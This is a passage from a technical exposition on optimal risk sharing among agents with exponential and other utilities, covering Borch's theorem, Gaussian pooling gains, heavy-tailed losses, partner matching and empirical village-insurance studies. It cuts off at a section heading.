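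The sharing rule is linear when every agent's risk tolerance changes at the same rate β per unit of wealth. As the total loss rises by one unit, agent i pays t_i/Σt_j more, where t_i is its current tolerance, so its tolerance changes by −β t_i/Σt_j. Relative to t_i, this change is −β/Σt_j, which is the same for every agent. The ratios between the agents' tolerances therefore stay constant, and so do their shares of each further loss. Schumacher (2018), in *Linear versus Nonlinear Allocation Rules in Risk Sharing under Financial Fairness*, also gives the converse, that a linear rule is Pareto optimal only if the agents have the same "cautiousness" β under that rule.

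Exponential utility is the case β = 0. For any other β, a side payment changes the agents' wealth, which changes their tolerances and hence their shares. Borch gives an example with two companies whose utility functions are b_1x − x² and b_2x − x². Let k, without a subscript, be company 1's Pareto weight divided by company 2's. Borch's condition gives

b_2 − 2(w_2 − Y_2) = k (b_1 − 2(w_1 − Y_1)).

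Substituting Y_2 = S − Y_1 and solving for Y_1 shows that company 1 pays S/(1 + k) plus a constant, and company 2 pays kS/(1 + k) minus the same constant. If both companies have wealth of 10 and b = 50, each pays half the total when k = 1. When k = 2, company 1 pays a third of the total and receives 5.

The table shows how the shares move for two agents with the same utility function when agent 1's weight doubles.

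| Utility function | Risk tolerance at wealth x | Agent 1's share, equal weights | Agent 1's share, double weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −exp(−x/τ) | τ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| bx − x² | b/2 − x | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| ln x | x | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| √x | 2x | 1/2 | 4/5 |

A higher weight leaves agent 1 richer. With quadratic utility, this makes the agent less tolerant of risk, so it takes a smaller share of the loss, whereas with logarithmic or square-root utility it becomes more tolerant and takes a larger share. In all three cases, agents who negotiate over side payments must renegotiate the shares at the same time.

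Exponential utility is also the only function in the table that is defined and increasing at every level of wealth. This matters when the total loss is Gaussian and so has no upper limit. *Anonymized risk sharing* (2022) notes that its power-utility example rules out such a loss.

When agents' utility functions come from different families, the sharing rule is usually curved, as it was for the exponential and logarithmic agents. Borch's pairing of a logarithmic company with a quadratic one also gives a treaty resembling stop-loss cover. If both have wealth of 10, b = 50 and neither pays anything when there is no loss, the logarithmic company bears 40% of the first small loss but 14% of a further small loss once the total has reached 20.

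According to Schumacher, power utilities with different exponents also typically produce curved rules. One exception is two equally wealthy agents with the same utility function, who can split the total evenly whatever the function's shape. *Efficient Risk Sharing* (Pratt 2000) showed that such exceptions are isolated. A group can usually have only one efficient linear rule unless its members' utilities are all exponential, all logarithmic or all the same power.

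A group with mixed utility functions doesn't behave like a single agent, either, because whether it should accept a gamble can depend on how its members have divided their wealth. Suppose an agent with exponential utility and tolerance 2 and an agent with logarithmic utility are offered an even chance of gaining 5 or losing 3. If the logarithmic agent has wealth of 10, it would accept the gamble even on its own, so the pair should accept. If it has wealth of 1, it must keep its part of the loss below 1. The exponential agent would then have to risk losing more than 2, which no gain could make up for, so the pair should decline.

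Pratt and Zeckhauser found that, outside the HARA family, a group may accept a coin toss between two ventures even though it would reject either one alone. They compare this to a couple choosing between a tennis holiday in the Bahamas and a shopping trip to Paris. Each would rather stay at home than take the other's favourite trip, but both might agree to toss a coin. Similarly, each venture may suit a different member of the group. Pratt and Zeckhauser proved that every group outside the family faces choices like this at almost every starting level of wealth.

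### Does risk aversion fall with wealth?

The most common objection to exponential utility is that rich people and large firms seem more willing to take a given risk than poor people and small firms. *Pareto utility* proposes an alternative function for studying catastrophic risks, with absolute risk aversion that falls as wealth rises. (Its name has nothing to do with Pareto optimality.)

The difference hardly matters for small losses. At wealth 10, the square-root agent's cost for the coin toss between 0 and 4 was 2.13, compared with 2.10 for an exponential agent with the same tolerance of 20. But for a coin toss between losing 0 and losing 10, the agent's entire wealth, the costs are 7.50 and 5.62. An exponential function fitted to small risks can badly understate the cost of losses that could ruin an agent.

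In practice, analysts can choose a new risk tolerance when a firm grows. Smith cites a study of oil exploration by Walls and colleagues that suggests setting the tolerance at about a quarter of the exploration unit's annual budget. The model then treats the tolerance as fixed only for a single period. This doesn't help with a loss large enough to change the firm's tolerance before the period ends.

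Mu and colleagues point out that constant tolerance is also useful in practice when an analyst cannot observe an agent's wealth or other risks, since neither affects the agent's choices as long as the other risks are independent. Gerber connects constant tolerance with the older theory of ruin. An insurer that always charges exponential premiums with tolerance τ keeps its probability of ruin below exp(−x/τ), where x is its initial surplus. With a tolerance of 5 million and a surplus of 15 million, that limit is about 5%.

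### Rabin's calibration argument

The economist Matthew Rabin raised a broader objection in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000). He proved that anyone with a concave utility function who is even slightly averse to modest bets must be absurdly averse to large ones. This is because turning down a small favourable bet at many levels of wealth requires marginal utility to fall quickly over each short interval of wealth, and these falls multiply over longer intervals.

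Exponential utility makes this easy to see, because an agent who rejects a bet at one level of wealth rejects it at every level. If such an agent turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, their risk tolerance must be below about $1,100, and they would also turn down an even chance of losing $770 or gaining any amount.

Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006), in *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility*, replied that the premise is too strong. They calculated how risk averse someone must be to reject a small bet over a given range of wealth, and compared this with empirical estimates. They found that the absurd conclusions arise only at levels of risk aversion that the evidence does not support. On this view, people do not reject small favourable bets at every level of wealth. The reply is less convincing against later versions of Rabin's argument, which require the person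 to reject the bet only over a range of wealth less than 40,000 wide.

Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020) tested the possible explanations experimentally in *Resolving Rabin's paradox*. They concluded that people's choices violate expected utility because of reference dependence, meaning that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point instead of as levels of final wealth. They found no contribution from the curvature of utility. This suggests that an analyst should not estimate a firm's risk tolerance from how its managers respond to small personal bets.

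The tolerances in the three-firm example do not make the firms extremely cautious about small bets. Even firm A, with a tolerance of $2 million, would accept an even chance of losing $100,000 or gaining $110,000. But it would refuse an even chance of losing $1.4 million, however large the possible gain. If A's tolerance were one-sixth of its equity, as in Howard's interviews, that loss would be about 12% of its equity. Refusing such bets would be a serious flaw in a model of venture investment, where a small chance of an enormous gain may be the reason to invest. Loss sharing involves no such gains. A also bears only a fifth of the total loss, so the total would have to exceed expectations by $7 million to cost A an extra $1.4 million.

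## What jointly Gaussian losses add

The firms' shares of 20, 30 and 50 per cent are optimal whatever the distribution of the losses, but the value of the agreement is harder to work out. The group's cost, T ln E[exp(S/T)], depends on the whole distribution of the total loss S, including the rare outcomes that are hardest to estimate. If the losses are jointly Gaussian, the group needs to estimate only the mean and variance of S to calculate this cost.

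### The cost of a Gaussian payment

Let Y be a Gaussian payment with mean μ and variance σ². Its certainty-equivalent cost is τ ln E[exp(Y/τ)], where

E[exp(Y/τ)] = (1/(σ√(2π))) ∫ exp(y/τ − (y − μ)²/(2σ²)) dy.

Completing the square in the exponent gives

y/τ − (y − μ)²/(2σ²) = μ/τ + σ²/(2τ²) − (y − μ − σ²/τ)²/(2σ²).

The first two terms on the right do not contain y. The last term belongs to another Gaussian density, with the same variance and a mean of μ + σ²/τ, and any density integrates to one. The expectation is therefore exp(μ/τ + σ²/(2τ²)). Taking logarithms and multiplying by τ gives

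c = μ + σ²/(2τ).

The second term is the risk premium, the amount above the expected payment that the agent would pay to avoid the risk. Firm A has a mean loss of 4, a variance of 4 and a tolerance of 2, so its risk premium is 1 and its cost is 5. Halving a payment quarters its variance and therefore its premium, so two agents with equal tolerance who split a risk evenly together bear half the premium that one of them would bear alone.

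The formula is an approximation for other utility functions and distributions. Knispel, Laeven and Svindland (2018), in *Robust Optimal Risk Sharing and Risk Premia in Expanding Pools*, recall John Pratt's result that the premium for a small risk is about half the variance times the agent's absolute risk aversion. The earlier agent with square-root utility and wealth of 10 faces a coin toss between losing 0 and losing 4. The agent's expected wealth is 8, and absolute risk aversion at that wealth is 1/16. The approximation gives a cost of 2.125, and the true cost is 2.127.

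### The pooling gain

On its own, agent i bears a cost of μ_i + σ_i²/(2τ_i). In the pool it pays (τ_i/T)S + k_i. This is a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian losses plus a constant, so it is also Gaussian, and its variance is (τ_i/T)²V. The cost to agent i is then

(τ_i/T) E[S] + k_i + τ_i V/(2T²).

When these costs are added up, the side payments cancel and the tolerances sum to T, which leaves a total of E[S] + V/(2T). Subtracting this from the sum of the stand-alone costs gives

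pooling gain = ½ [Σ σ_i²/τ_i − V/T].

The means cancel because pooling does not change the expected total loss. The derivation also relies on the linear sharing rule, since under a stop-loss treaty an agent's payment would not be Gaussian even if every loss were.

For the three firms with independent losses, V = 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 and T = 10.

| | Expected loss | Risk premium | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
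| A alone | 4 | 1.000 | 5.000 |
| B alone | 4 | 0.667 | 4.667 |
| C alone | 4 | 0.400 | 4.400 |
| Sum of the three | 12 | 2.067 | 14.067 |
| Pool | 12 | 0.600 | 12.600 |

The pooling gain is 1.467 million, so pooling removes 71% of the firms' combined risk premium.

The gain can never be negative. Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026), in *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools*, derive expressions for individual agents' gains that add up to

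Σ Var(X_i − (τ_i/T)S)/(2τ_i).

Each term contains the variance of the difference between an agent's loss and its quota share of the total loss. This difference is the risk the agent trades away. The sum is zero only if every agent's loss already equals its quota share plus a constant, in which case the agents have no risk to exchange.

The premium can also be written as τ times ½(σ/τ)². *On the Expansion of Risk Pooling* (Anthropelos, Feng and Kim, 2024) calls σ/τ the deviation-tolerance ratio. The ratio is 1 for A, 0.67 for B, 0.4 for C and 0.35 for the pool, which has a standard deviation of √12 and a tolerance of 10. The pool's standard deviation is larger than any one firm's, but smaller relative to its tolerance.

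### Why each loss being Gaussian is not enough

The pooling formula requires every weighted sum of the losses to be Gaussian. Independent Gaussian losses meet this condition, but dependent ones may not.

Suppose that agent 1's loss X is standard normal, and that a fair coin, tossed independently of X, determines whether agent 2's loss is X or −X. Agent 2's loss is also standard normal, because the normal distribution is symmetric. The two losses are uncorrelated, since their product is equally likely to be X² or −X². But their sum is zero half the time and 2X the other half, so it is not Gaussian, because a Gaussian variable with positive variance takes any single value with probability zero.

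Let each agent have a tolerance of ½, so that T = 1. The sum has a variance of 2, and the formula gives a pooled cost of 1. The true cost is

ln[½ × 1 + ½ × exp(2)] = 1.434.

Each agent alone bears a cost of 1, so pooling saves 0.566, whereas the formula predicts a saving of 1. An even split is still optimal and still benefits both agents, but they would badly overestimate the gain if they relied on the formula. The formula fails because the two losses always have the same size, so they either cancel or add up to twice that size, which the correlation of zero does not show.

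The error is much smaller for more tolerant agents. If T were 5, the true cost would be 0.204 and the formula would give 0.200.

### Skewed losses

Insurance claims are usually skewed, with many small losses and a few large ones, and are commonly modeled with a gamma distribution. A gamma distribution with shape 4 and scale 1 has the same mean and variance as the firms' Gaussian losses, but it takes no negative values and has a longer upper tail. The chance of a loss above 10 is 1.0% under the gamma and 0.13% under the Gaussian.

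For this distribution, E[exp(Y/τ)] = (1 − 1/τ)^(−4) when τ is greater than 1, so the cost is −4τ ln(1 − 1/τ). The sum of three independent such losses is a gamma variable with shape 12, and the pool's cost is −120 ln(0.9).

| | Variance formula | True cost with gamma losses | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 5.000 | 5.545 | 0.545 |
| B alone | 4.667 | 4.866 | 0.199 |
| C alone | 4.400 | 4.463 | 0.063 |
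| Pool | 12.600 | 12.643 | 0.043 |
| Pooling gain | 1.467 | 2.230 | 0.764 |

The formula understates A's stand-alone risk premium by 35% but the pool's by only 7%, so the firms gain about 50% more from pooling than it predicts.

A series expansion explains the difference. For any distribution with a finite exponential cost at tolerances near and above τ, the cost can be expanded, when τ is large enough, as

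c = κ_1 + κ_2/(2τ) + κ_3/(6τ²) + κ_4/(24τ³) + ...

The coefficients κ_1, κ_2 and so on are the cumulants of the distribution. The first is the mean and the second is the variance. The third is positive if the distribution has a longer upper tail, and the fourth is positive if, roughly, extreme outcomes in either direction are more common than in a Gaussian distribution with the same variance. All the cumulants of a Gaussian distribution after the second are zero, so the variance formula is exact for Gaussian losses.

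With gamma losses, the series is 4 + 1 + 0.333 + 0.125 + 0.050 + ... for firm A and 12 + 0.6 + 0.04 + 0.003 + ... for the pool. The cumulants of independent losses add, so the pool's third cumulant is three times A's. But the series divides it by the squared tolerance, which is 100 for the pool and 4 for A.

The variance formula can also overstate the cost. For the coin toss between 0 and 4, it gives an agent with tolerance 2 a cost of 3, compared with the true 2.87. The coin toss has a third cumulant of zero because it is symmetric, and a negative fourth cumulant because it has no tails.

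The terms after the variance matter less as the pool grows. When n agents with the same utility function share n independent losses from the same distribution, Knispel and colleagues prove that, under conditions that include a finite fourth moment, the sum of the agents' risk premiums approaches half the variance of one loss times each agent's absolute risk aversion as n grows. For agents with tolerance 2 and gamma losses, this limit is 1. The combined premium is 1.545 for one agent, 1.035 for ten and 1.003 for a hundred. Without sharing, the hundred agents' premiums would total 154.5.

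The improvement comes from sharing the losses. A single agent with exponential utility who took on a hundred such losses would still bear a premium of 1.545 on each, so accumulating losses without sharing them does not reduce the premium per loss.

### Negative losses

The 2.3% chance that a firm's Gaussian loss is negative has almost no effect on the valuation. Replacing every negative loss with zero would raise firm A's expected loss by about 17,000 but its certainty-equivalent cost by only about 1,000, because exponential utility gives most weight to large losses. In the integral for A's cost, the factor exp(y/τ) moves the centre of the distribution from 4 to 6, which makes negative values even rarer.

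For the same reason, the upper tail matters much more. A Gaussian model that fits ordinary losses well may still estimate A's cost poorly if it assigns too little probability to losses of 8 or 10.

### Heavy tails

With heavy-tailed losses, the variance formula's error can be infinite. If A's loss were lognormal with mean 4 and variance 4, the formula would give a cost of 5, but the true cost would be infinite at any risk tolerance. Sharing cannot fix this if E[exp(S/T)] is infinite, because by the Hölder inequality used earlier, every division then leaves at least one agent with an infinite cost. The quota shares still satisfy Borch's condition in every outcome, but comparing expected utilities no longer shows that they are better than not sharing.

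The Pareto distribution, often used for catastrophes, can have an even heavier tail. In its simplest form, a loss exceeds x with probability x^(−α) for every x of at least 1. A smaller tail index α means a heavier tail, and the expected loss is infinite if α is 1 or less. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) shows that in that case a weighted average of independent losses of this kind first-order stochastically dominates a single loss, meaning that the average is at least as likely to exceed any given amount.

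To see why, suppose two firms split their losses evenly. A single loss must then exceed 2t to make a firm pay more than t, but either loss can do so. For large t, the chance that a firm pays more than t is roughly 2 × (2t)^(−α), which is 2^(1−α) times the chance without sharing. Sharing halves this chance if α is 2 but raises it by 41% if α is ½.

When α is exactly 1, this rough calculation shows no change, but the exact chance of paying more than t rises from 1/t to

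1/t + ln(2t − 1)/(2t²).

The chance of paying more than 2 rises from 50% to 64%, and the chance of paying more than 10 rises from 10% to 11.5%.

These results do not contradict Borch's theorem. An agent with exponential utility has an expected utility of minus infinity with or without sharing, so it cannot compare the two. The results apply to agents whose measure of risk remains finite. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, give the example of a company with limited liability, which is indifferent to further losses once insolvent. Another example is a company that uses Value-at-Risk, the amount that its loss has a given probability, such as 99%, of not exceeding.

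Chen, Embrechts and Wang also study a market in which such agents can trade portions of their losses. In any equilibrium, each agent holds only one loss, either their own or one taken in a swap of whole positions. But when the losses have finite means and the agents judge a position by its average loss in the worst outcomes, they find an equilibrium with full proportional sharing. Even with infinite means, everyone may gain if outside investors, who have no initial losses and are more willing to bear risk, each take a small part of one loss. This spreads the loss over more people without exposing anyone to several losses.

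### Do infinite means matter in practice?

Real losses are finite, and an insurer can cap what it covers. A cap makes every expectation finite, so risk-averse agents with the same exponential utility again gain from pooling independent losses from the same distribution. But the valuation can then depend mostly on the cap. For a Pareto loss with α = 1 and an agent with a risk tolerance of 10, a cap of 100 gives an expected loss of 5.6 and a certainty-equivalent cost of 55. Raising the cap to 1,000 increases the expected loss only to 7.9 but increases the certainty-equivalent cost to 931.

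Standing alone may also still give a lower Value-at-Risk. If two such losses are each capped at 100, an even split raises the chance of paying more than any given amount between 1 and 50. Whether the two firms should pool therefore depends on whether they care more about those payments or about the rare payments near 100, which pooling makes less likely.

Chen and colleagues collect estimates of the tail index from many fields. Those for nuclear accidents and cyber losses lie between 0.6 and 0.7, while those for earthquakes range from 0.6 to 1.5. They estimate an index of 0.85 from data on the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.78 to 0.92. The estimate for a French insurer's marine losses is 0.92, but the interval extends to 1.16, and the mean is finite when the index exceeds 1. Some cost overruns in information technology projects also appear to have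 an index of 1 or less, so it is risky to assume that overruns are Gaussian.

These estimates describe the tail within the range of the data and cannot prove that the mean is infinite. The tail index alone also does not determine whether pooling hurts. Liu and Mao (2026), in *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions*, show that two losses can have essentially the same tail, yet only one of them always gets worse with pooling. They also construct an accumulating loss for which this effect is absent over a short period but appears over any sufficiently long one.

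The number of members can also matter. Suppose a loss doubles with each toss of a coin until the coin lands heads, as in the St Petersburg lottery. In *Nonparametric tests for stochastic dominance between linear combinations of risks*, Lando and Oliveira (2026) report that the average of two such losses stochastically dominates a single loss, but the average of three does not. They propose testing the effect of a particular pooling arrangement directly from claims data, without first choosing a family of distributions.

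## How different risk aversions change the division

For Gaussian losses, the pooled cost is E[S] + V/(2T), so it depends on the agents' risk aversions only through T, the sum of their risk tolerances. The individual tolerances determine how much of the risk each agent bears.

### Shares follow tolerance, not losses

Firm A pays 20% of the total because it has 20% of the group's tolerance. The size and riskiness of its own loss make no difference. If A's loss had a standard deviation of 6 instead of 2, A would contribute 36 of the pool's 44 units of variance, but its best share would still be 20%. Alone, A would bear a risk premium of 9 million. In the pool, the premium on the total would be 2.2 million, of which A would bear 0.44 million. B and C would want compensation for taking on so much of A's risk, and A would provide it through its side payment, because giving A a larger share would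 raise the joint cost.

Even an agent with no loss of its own should take a share. If an investor with a tolerance of 10 joined the three original firms, the total tolerance T would double to 20. The investor would bear half of the total loss, each firm's share would halve, and the pooled cost would fall from 12.6 million to 12.3 million.

### Tolerances add

Raising firm C's tolerance from 5 to 15 again raises T to 20, so the joint cost falls by the same amount. The table shows how the division changes with C's tolerance when A's is fixed at 2 and B's at 3.

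| C's tolerance | A's share | B's share | C's share | Pooled cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 13.20 |
| 5 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 12.60 |
| 15 | 10% | 15% | 75% | 12.30 |
| 95 | 2% | 3% | 95% | 12.06 |
| Infinite | 0% | 0% | 100% | 12.00 |

When C's tolerance rises from 5 to 15, every firm's risk premium falls. A's drops from 0.12 million to 0.03 million and B's from 0.18 million to 0.045 million. Even C's drops, from 0.30 million to 0.225 million, because its higher tolerance outweighs its larger share of the loss.

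The pooling gain hardly changes, rising from 1.467 million to 1.5 million, because a more tolerant C would also bear a lower cost of risk without pooling. The gain is lower in between, at about 1.452 million when C's tolerance is 7. Extra tolerance reduces the gain as long as the ratio of C's standard deviation to its tolerance is higher than the same ratio for the pool.

If all the agents have the same risk tolerance, they pay equal shares. Three firms with tolerances of 3.33 would each pay a third of the total, and their pooled cost would still be 12.6 million because the tolerances would sum to 10.

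A risk-neutral agent takes all the risk because its marginal utility is the same in every outcome. Borch's condition then makes every other agent's marginal utility constant too, so the others make fixed payments. If two agents are risk neutral, they can split the risk in any way, since neither minds bearing it.

A very risk-averse agent takes almost none of the risk but adds a great deal to the gain from pooling. With a risk tolerance of 0.1, C would bear a cost of 24 million alone. In the pool, it would pay 2% of the total loss plus its side payment, and the joint cost for all three firms would be only 13.18 million. C might therefore be tempted to misstate its tolerance, but the calculation assumes that everyone knows it.

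### Who should pair with whom

Some risk-sharing arrangements involve only two parties, such as a landlord and a tenant. Suppose four agents have risk tolerances of 1, 1, 5 and 5 and independent Gaussian losses, each with variance v, and can share risk only in pairs. A pair's total loss has variance 2v, so its risk premium is v divided by the pair's combined risk tolerance.

| Pairing | Combined tolerances | Risk premiums | Sum |
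|---|---|---|---|
| Like with like | 2 and 10 | 0.5v and 0.1v | 0.6v |
| Unlike agents | 6 and 6 | 0.167v and 0.167v | 0.333v |

Pairing agents with different risk tolerances is cheaper because extra tolerance saves the most for a pair that has little. Raising one pair's tolerance from 2 to 6 saves 0.333v, while lowering the other's from 10 to 6 costs only 0.067v.

Agents who can negotiate side payments have an incentive to move to the arrangement with the lower total premium. Suppose they start in pairs of equally risk-averse agents, where each averse agent bears a premium of 0.25v and each tolerant agent bears 0.05v. If one of each kind forms a new pair, the averse agent's premium falls by 0.222v and the tolerant agent's rises by 0.089v. Both gain if the averse agent pays the tolerant one more than 0.089v but less than 0.222v.

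Wang (2014), in *Risk Sorting, Portfolio Choice, and Endogenous Informal Insurance*, proves a general version of this result for two groups of agents with exponential utility, such as landowners and farmers. If every possible pair faces the same risk, the most risk-tolerant landowner pairs with the most risk-averse farmer, the second most tolerant with the second most averse, and so on. Wang cites Ackerberg and Botticini's study of medieval Tuscany, which found that landlords and tenants paired up this way.

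The result depends on side payments. *Heterogeneity and the Formation of Risk-Sharing Coalitions* (Jaramillo, Kempf and Moizeau, 2011) studies groups whose members share risk in proportion to tolerance but cannot charge one another for joining. In the example above, a tolerant agent would then refuse an averse partner, because sharing would raise the tolerant agent's premium from 0.05v to 0.139v without compensation. Everyone wants tolerant partners, so the most tolerant agents form one group, the most tolerant of those left form the next, and so on. If the agents are equally tolerant but their losses have different variances, the least risky agents group together.

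### When partners choose their projects

Side payments do not always lead to unlike pairs, because partners may also choose which risks to take. In Wang's model, each pair picks one project from a range in which higher expected returns come with higher variance. Suppose that returns are normal and that a project with expected return p has variance p^a, where a is greater than 1. A pair with combined tolerance T values the project at

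p − p^a/(2T).

The best project satisfies a p^(a−1) = 2T, and its value to the pair is

(1 − 1/a)(2T/a)^(1/(a−1)).

This value is proportional to T raised to the power 1/(a − 1). If a is greater than 2, each extra unit of tolerance adds less value than the last, so spreading tolerance evenly between the pairs is best. If a is less than 2, each extra unit adds more, so concentrating tolerance in one pair is best. The table compares the two cases for agents with tolerances of 1, 1, 5 and 5.

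| | Value of like pairs | Value of unlike pairs |
|---|---|---|
| a = 3 | 0.77 + 1.72 = 2.49 | 1.33 + 1.33 = 2.67 |
| a = 1.5 | 2.37 + 59.26 = 61.63 | 21.33 + 21.33 = 42.67 |

When a is 1.5, the standard deviation grows more slowly than the expected return, so more ambitious projects offer agents who can bear the risk more return per unit of standard deviation. A tolerant agent then earns more by sharing an ambitious project with another tolerant agent than by insuring an averse one. Wang proves that the same comparison between the growth of standard deviation and expected return determines the pairing for a wide class of other return distributions, including skewed ones.

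Agents with similar risk aversion also pair up if they can choose their projects but must split the returns in a fixed way, for example because a law requires equal shares. The more risk-averse partner then cannot pay the less risk-averse one to bear more of the risk. Wang notes that this pairing agrees with an experiment by Attanasio and colleagues, in which people chose their own gambles but had to share the winnings equally.

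These changes in partnership can undermine well-meant policies. Suppose a government stabilises crop prices, leaving the average price of each crop unchanged but reducing the variance most for the riskiest crops. Every farmer would benefit if partnerships stayed the same, but the policy may make riskier crops so attractive that risk-tolerant farmers leave their risk-averse partners and pair with each other. In Wang's example, the most risk-averse farmers end up worse off than before because they have lost the partners who insured them.

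### Couples who share all their consumption

So far, one partner has always been able to bear more of a risk than the other, but couples who consume everything together cannot divide risk this way. In *Portfolio Choice of Spouses with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences over Shared Household Consumption*, Aliyev (2026) studies such couples, who choose how much of their wealth to invest in a risky asset by maximising a weighted sum of the spouses' expected utilities. Aliyev finds that when one spouse becomes more risk averse, the couple may take more risk.

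In one of Aliyev's examples, the spouses have exponential utility, equal weights and joint wealth of 2. The risky asset has a normally distributed return with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 20%, while the safe asset has a return of zero. The first spouse has a risk tolerance of 0.5 and would put 62.5% of their wealth in the risky asset. The table shows the effect of lowering the second spouse's risk tolerance.

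| Second spouse's tolerance | Second spouse's preferred risky share | Couple's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.33 | 41.7% | 58.9% |
| 0.25 | 31.3% | 61.3% |
| 0.17 | 20.8% | 62.4% |

The couple's choice falls at first but then returns almost to the first spouse's preferred level. This happens because Aliyev writes each utility function so that marginal utility at consumption C is exp(−C/τ), where τ is the spouse's risk tolerance. At a consumption of 2, marginal utility is 0.018 for a tolerance of 0.5 but only 0.0003 for a tolerance of 0.25. With fixed weights, the more averse spouse's preferences therefore have very little influence on the choice.

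The reversal depends partly on the units in which utility is measured, because fixed weights do not give the spouses fixed influence when their utility functions change. Aliyev proposes choosing the level of risk at which one spouse would pay as much for slightly less risk as the other would need in compensation. Under this rule, the couple always takes less risk when either spouse becomes more risk-averse. Aliyev also proves that, with exponential utility, the original method cannot produce a reversal while the spouse becoming more averse is still the less averse of the two.

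If the same couple could divide their consumption, they would invest 2.5T in the risky asset, whatever the weights. As the second spouse's tolerance fell from 0.5 to 0.17, the couple's investment would fall steadily from 2.5 to 1.67.

### Testing for efficient sharing

Economists have mostly tested the theory with data on household consumption, treating a fall in income as a loss and a fall in consumption as a payment. By the mutuality principle, a household's own income should have no separate effect on its consumption. Its consumption should respond to the group's total income, in proportion to the household's risk tolerance.

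*Risk and Insurance in Village India* (Townsend, 1994) used a survey, begun in 1975, of 40 households in each of three Indian villages, from landless labourers to large farmers. Townsend mainly tested whether a household's consumption rose relative to the village average when its own income rose. This should not happen if all households are equally tolerant of risk and share it fully. He rejected full insurance statistically but called it a "surprisingly good benchmark" because households' consumption moved with the village average.

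### How assuming equal tolerances biases the test

Suppose households A, B and C share risk perfectly in proportions of 20%, 30% and 50%. In a bad year, their total income falls by 12.

| | Change in own income | Change in consumption | Difference from average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −2.4 | +1.6 |
| B | −4 | −3.6 | +0.4 |
| C | −6 | −6.0 | −2.0 |

In a good year, all the signs reverse. Regressing the last column on own income over both years gives a coefficient of 0.13. An economist who assumed equal tolerances would conclude that households bear some of their own risk, even though they share it perfectly. The coefficient is positive because the most tolerant household, C, also has the income that varies most with the total. If A and C swapped incomes, the coefficient would be −0.13, and the same bias could hide a real failure to share risk.

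Mazzocco and Saini (2008), in *Testing Efficient Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences*, prove that the test is biased against efficient sharing when the incomes of more risk-tolerant households vary more with the total. They argue that this is likely, because these households have more reason to choose risky work. Townsend had also run a test that assumed exponential utility and allowed for unequal tolerances, but he had only six or ten observations per estimate, so Mazzocco and Saini consider the results too imprecise to interpret.

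Sam Schulhofer-Wohl identified the same bias in 2011 and proposed a test that allows for different tolerances without estimating them. The test needs many households but works with shorter records for each. According to *Heterogeneity and risk sharing in village economies* (Chiappori, Samphantharak and colleagues, 2014), his estimates for the United States suggest that the cost of separating consumption from income is about a tenth as large as households' risk aversion. In his model, a household whose income falls by 10% while the total stays the same would then cut its consumption by roughly 0.9%, so insurance would be incomplete but substantial.

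### Villages and castes in India

Mazzocco and Saini studied Townsend's three villages again, using monthly data covering nine or ten years. For about 400 pairs of households in each village, they estimated how each household's spending changed with the pair's total. If two households with the same risk tolerance share risk efficiently, the one with the higher Pareto weight always spends more, so their spending curves cannot cross. Crossing curves are therefore evidence of different risk tolerances. Sharing is inefficient if one household spends less when the pair's total rises, or if a household's spending depends on its own non-labour income after accounting for the total.

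In a 2008 draft, Mazzocco and Saini rejected equal preferences for about 25% of household pairs in one village, 16% in another and 35% in the third. Using the test based on non-labour income, they rejected efficient sharing for only 2 to 5% of pairs. When they tested efficient sharing within castes, 12 of the 13 castes passed, and only one of 78 pairs failed in the remaining caste. The published version, Mazzocco and Saini (2012), also rejects efficiency for villages but not for castes. This suggests that households mainly insure other members of their own caste.

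The 2012 article also reported that the standard test, which assumes equal tolerances, rejected efficient sharing in all 13 castes. This made the correction for unequal tolerances seem very important. But in a comment with the same title, Shrinivas and Fafchamps showed that the published table listed the wrong coefficients and that the caste-level tests used village averages instead of caste averages. After they fixed both errors, the standard test rejected efficiency in five castes, and in only one after adjusting for multiple testing. Mazzocco and Saini acknowledged the errors in an erratum.

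Shrinivas and Fafchamps also reran the test on the monthly data using Townsend's method. An extra rupee of non-labour income was associated with an increase in spending, relative to the village average, of 0.015 rupees in one village, 0.003 in another and 0.009 in the third. After they corrected for multiple tests, only the first result was evidence against full insurance. So the bias from assuming equal tolerances exists in theory but seems to have had little effect on the conclusions about castes.

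### Villages in Thailand

Chiappori and colleagues studied 505 households in 16 Thai villages over 84 months, from 1999 to 2005. They assumed full insurance within each village and estimated each household's risk tolerance from how closely its consumption moved with its neighbours' consumption. This method gives only relative tolerances, so they set the average in each village to 1. They multiplied the logarithm of each household's consumption by its estimated risk aversion. Under efficient sharing, a shock to the village should change this product equally for every household, and a household's own income should have no further effect.

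Own income had a statistically significant effect in only one of the 16 villages. When the researchers combined all the villages, they narrowly rejected full insurance (p = 0.045) and strongly rejected equal risk tolerances (p of about one in ten million). When they used the standard test, which ignores differences in risk tolerance, they did not reject full insurance. In Thailand too, correcting for these differences matters more for understanding who bears risk than for judging whether households share it.

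These differences in tolerance affect who would benefit from a safer economy. Chiappori and colleagues estimate that a household with average tolerance would typically give up around 1% of its consumption to remove all village-level risk. But in one village, a household five times as tolerant as average would lose about 4% of its consumption if the risk disappeared, because its neighbours would no longer pay it to bear that risk.

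The evidence is weaker for the prediction that consumption responds to the total in proportion to tolerance. Chiappori and colleagues infer tolerance from that response, so their main data cannot also test the prediction. If insurance is incomplete, their estimates partly reflect how much a household's income varies with the village's. They calculate that this accounts for at most 9% of the estimate if insurance is at least as good as in the United States. In separate work, they estimated tolerance from households' investment choices, without assuming full insurance. The two sets of estimates were positively correlated in most villages, as the theory predicts.

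Chiappori and colleagues also did not test exponential utility or fixed linear shares. They assumed constant relative risk aversion, under which a household's tolerance for a given monetary loss rises with its consumption. Fafchamps and Shrinivas have since proposed a test for Indian villages in *Risk Pooling and Precautionary Saving in Village Economies*. Their test allows for differences in patience as well as risk tolerance, and for group saving against future shocks.

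## How correlation between losses changes the result

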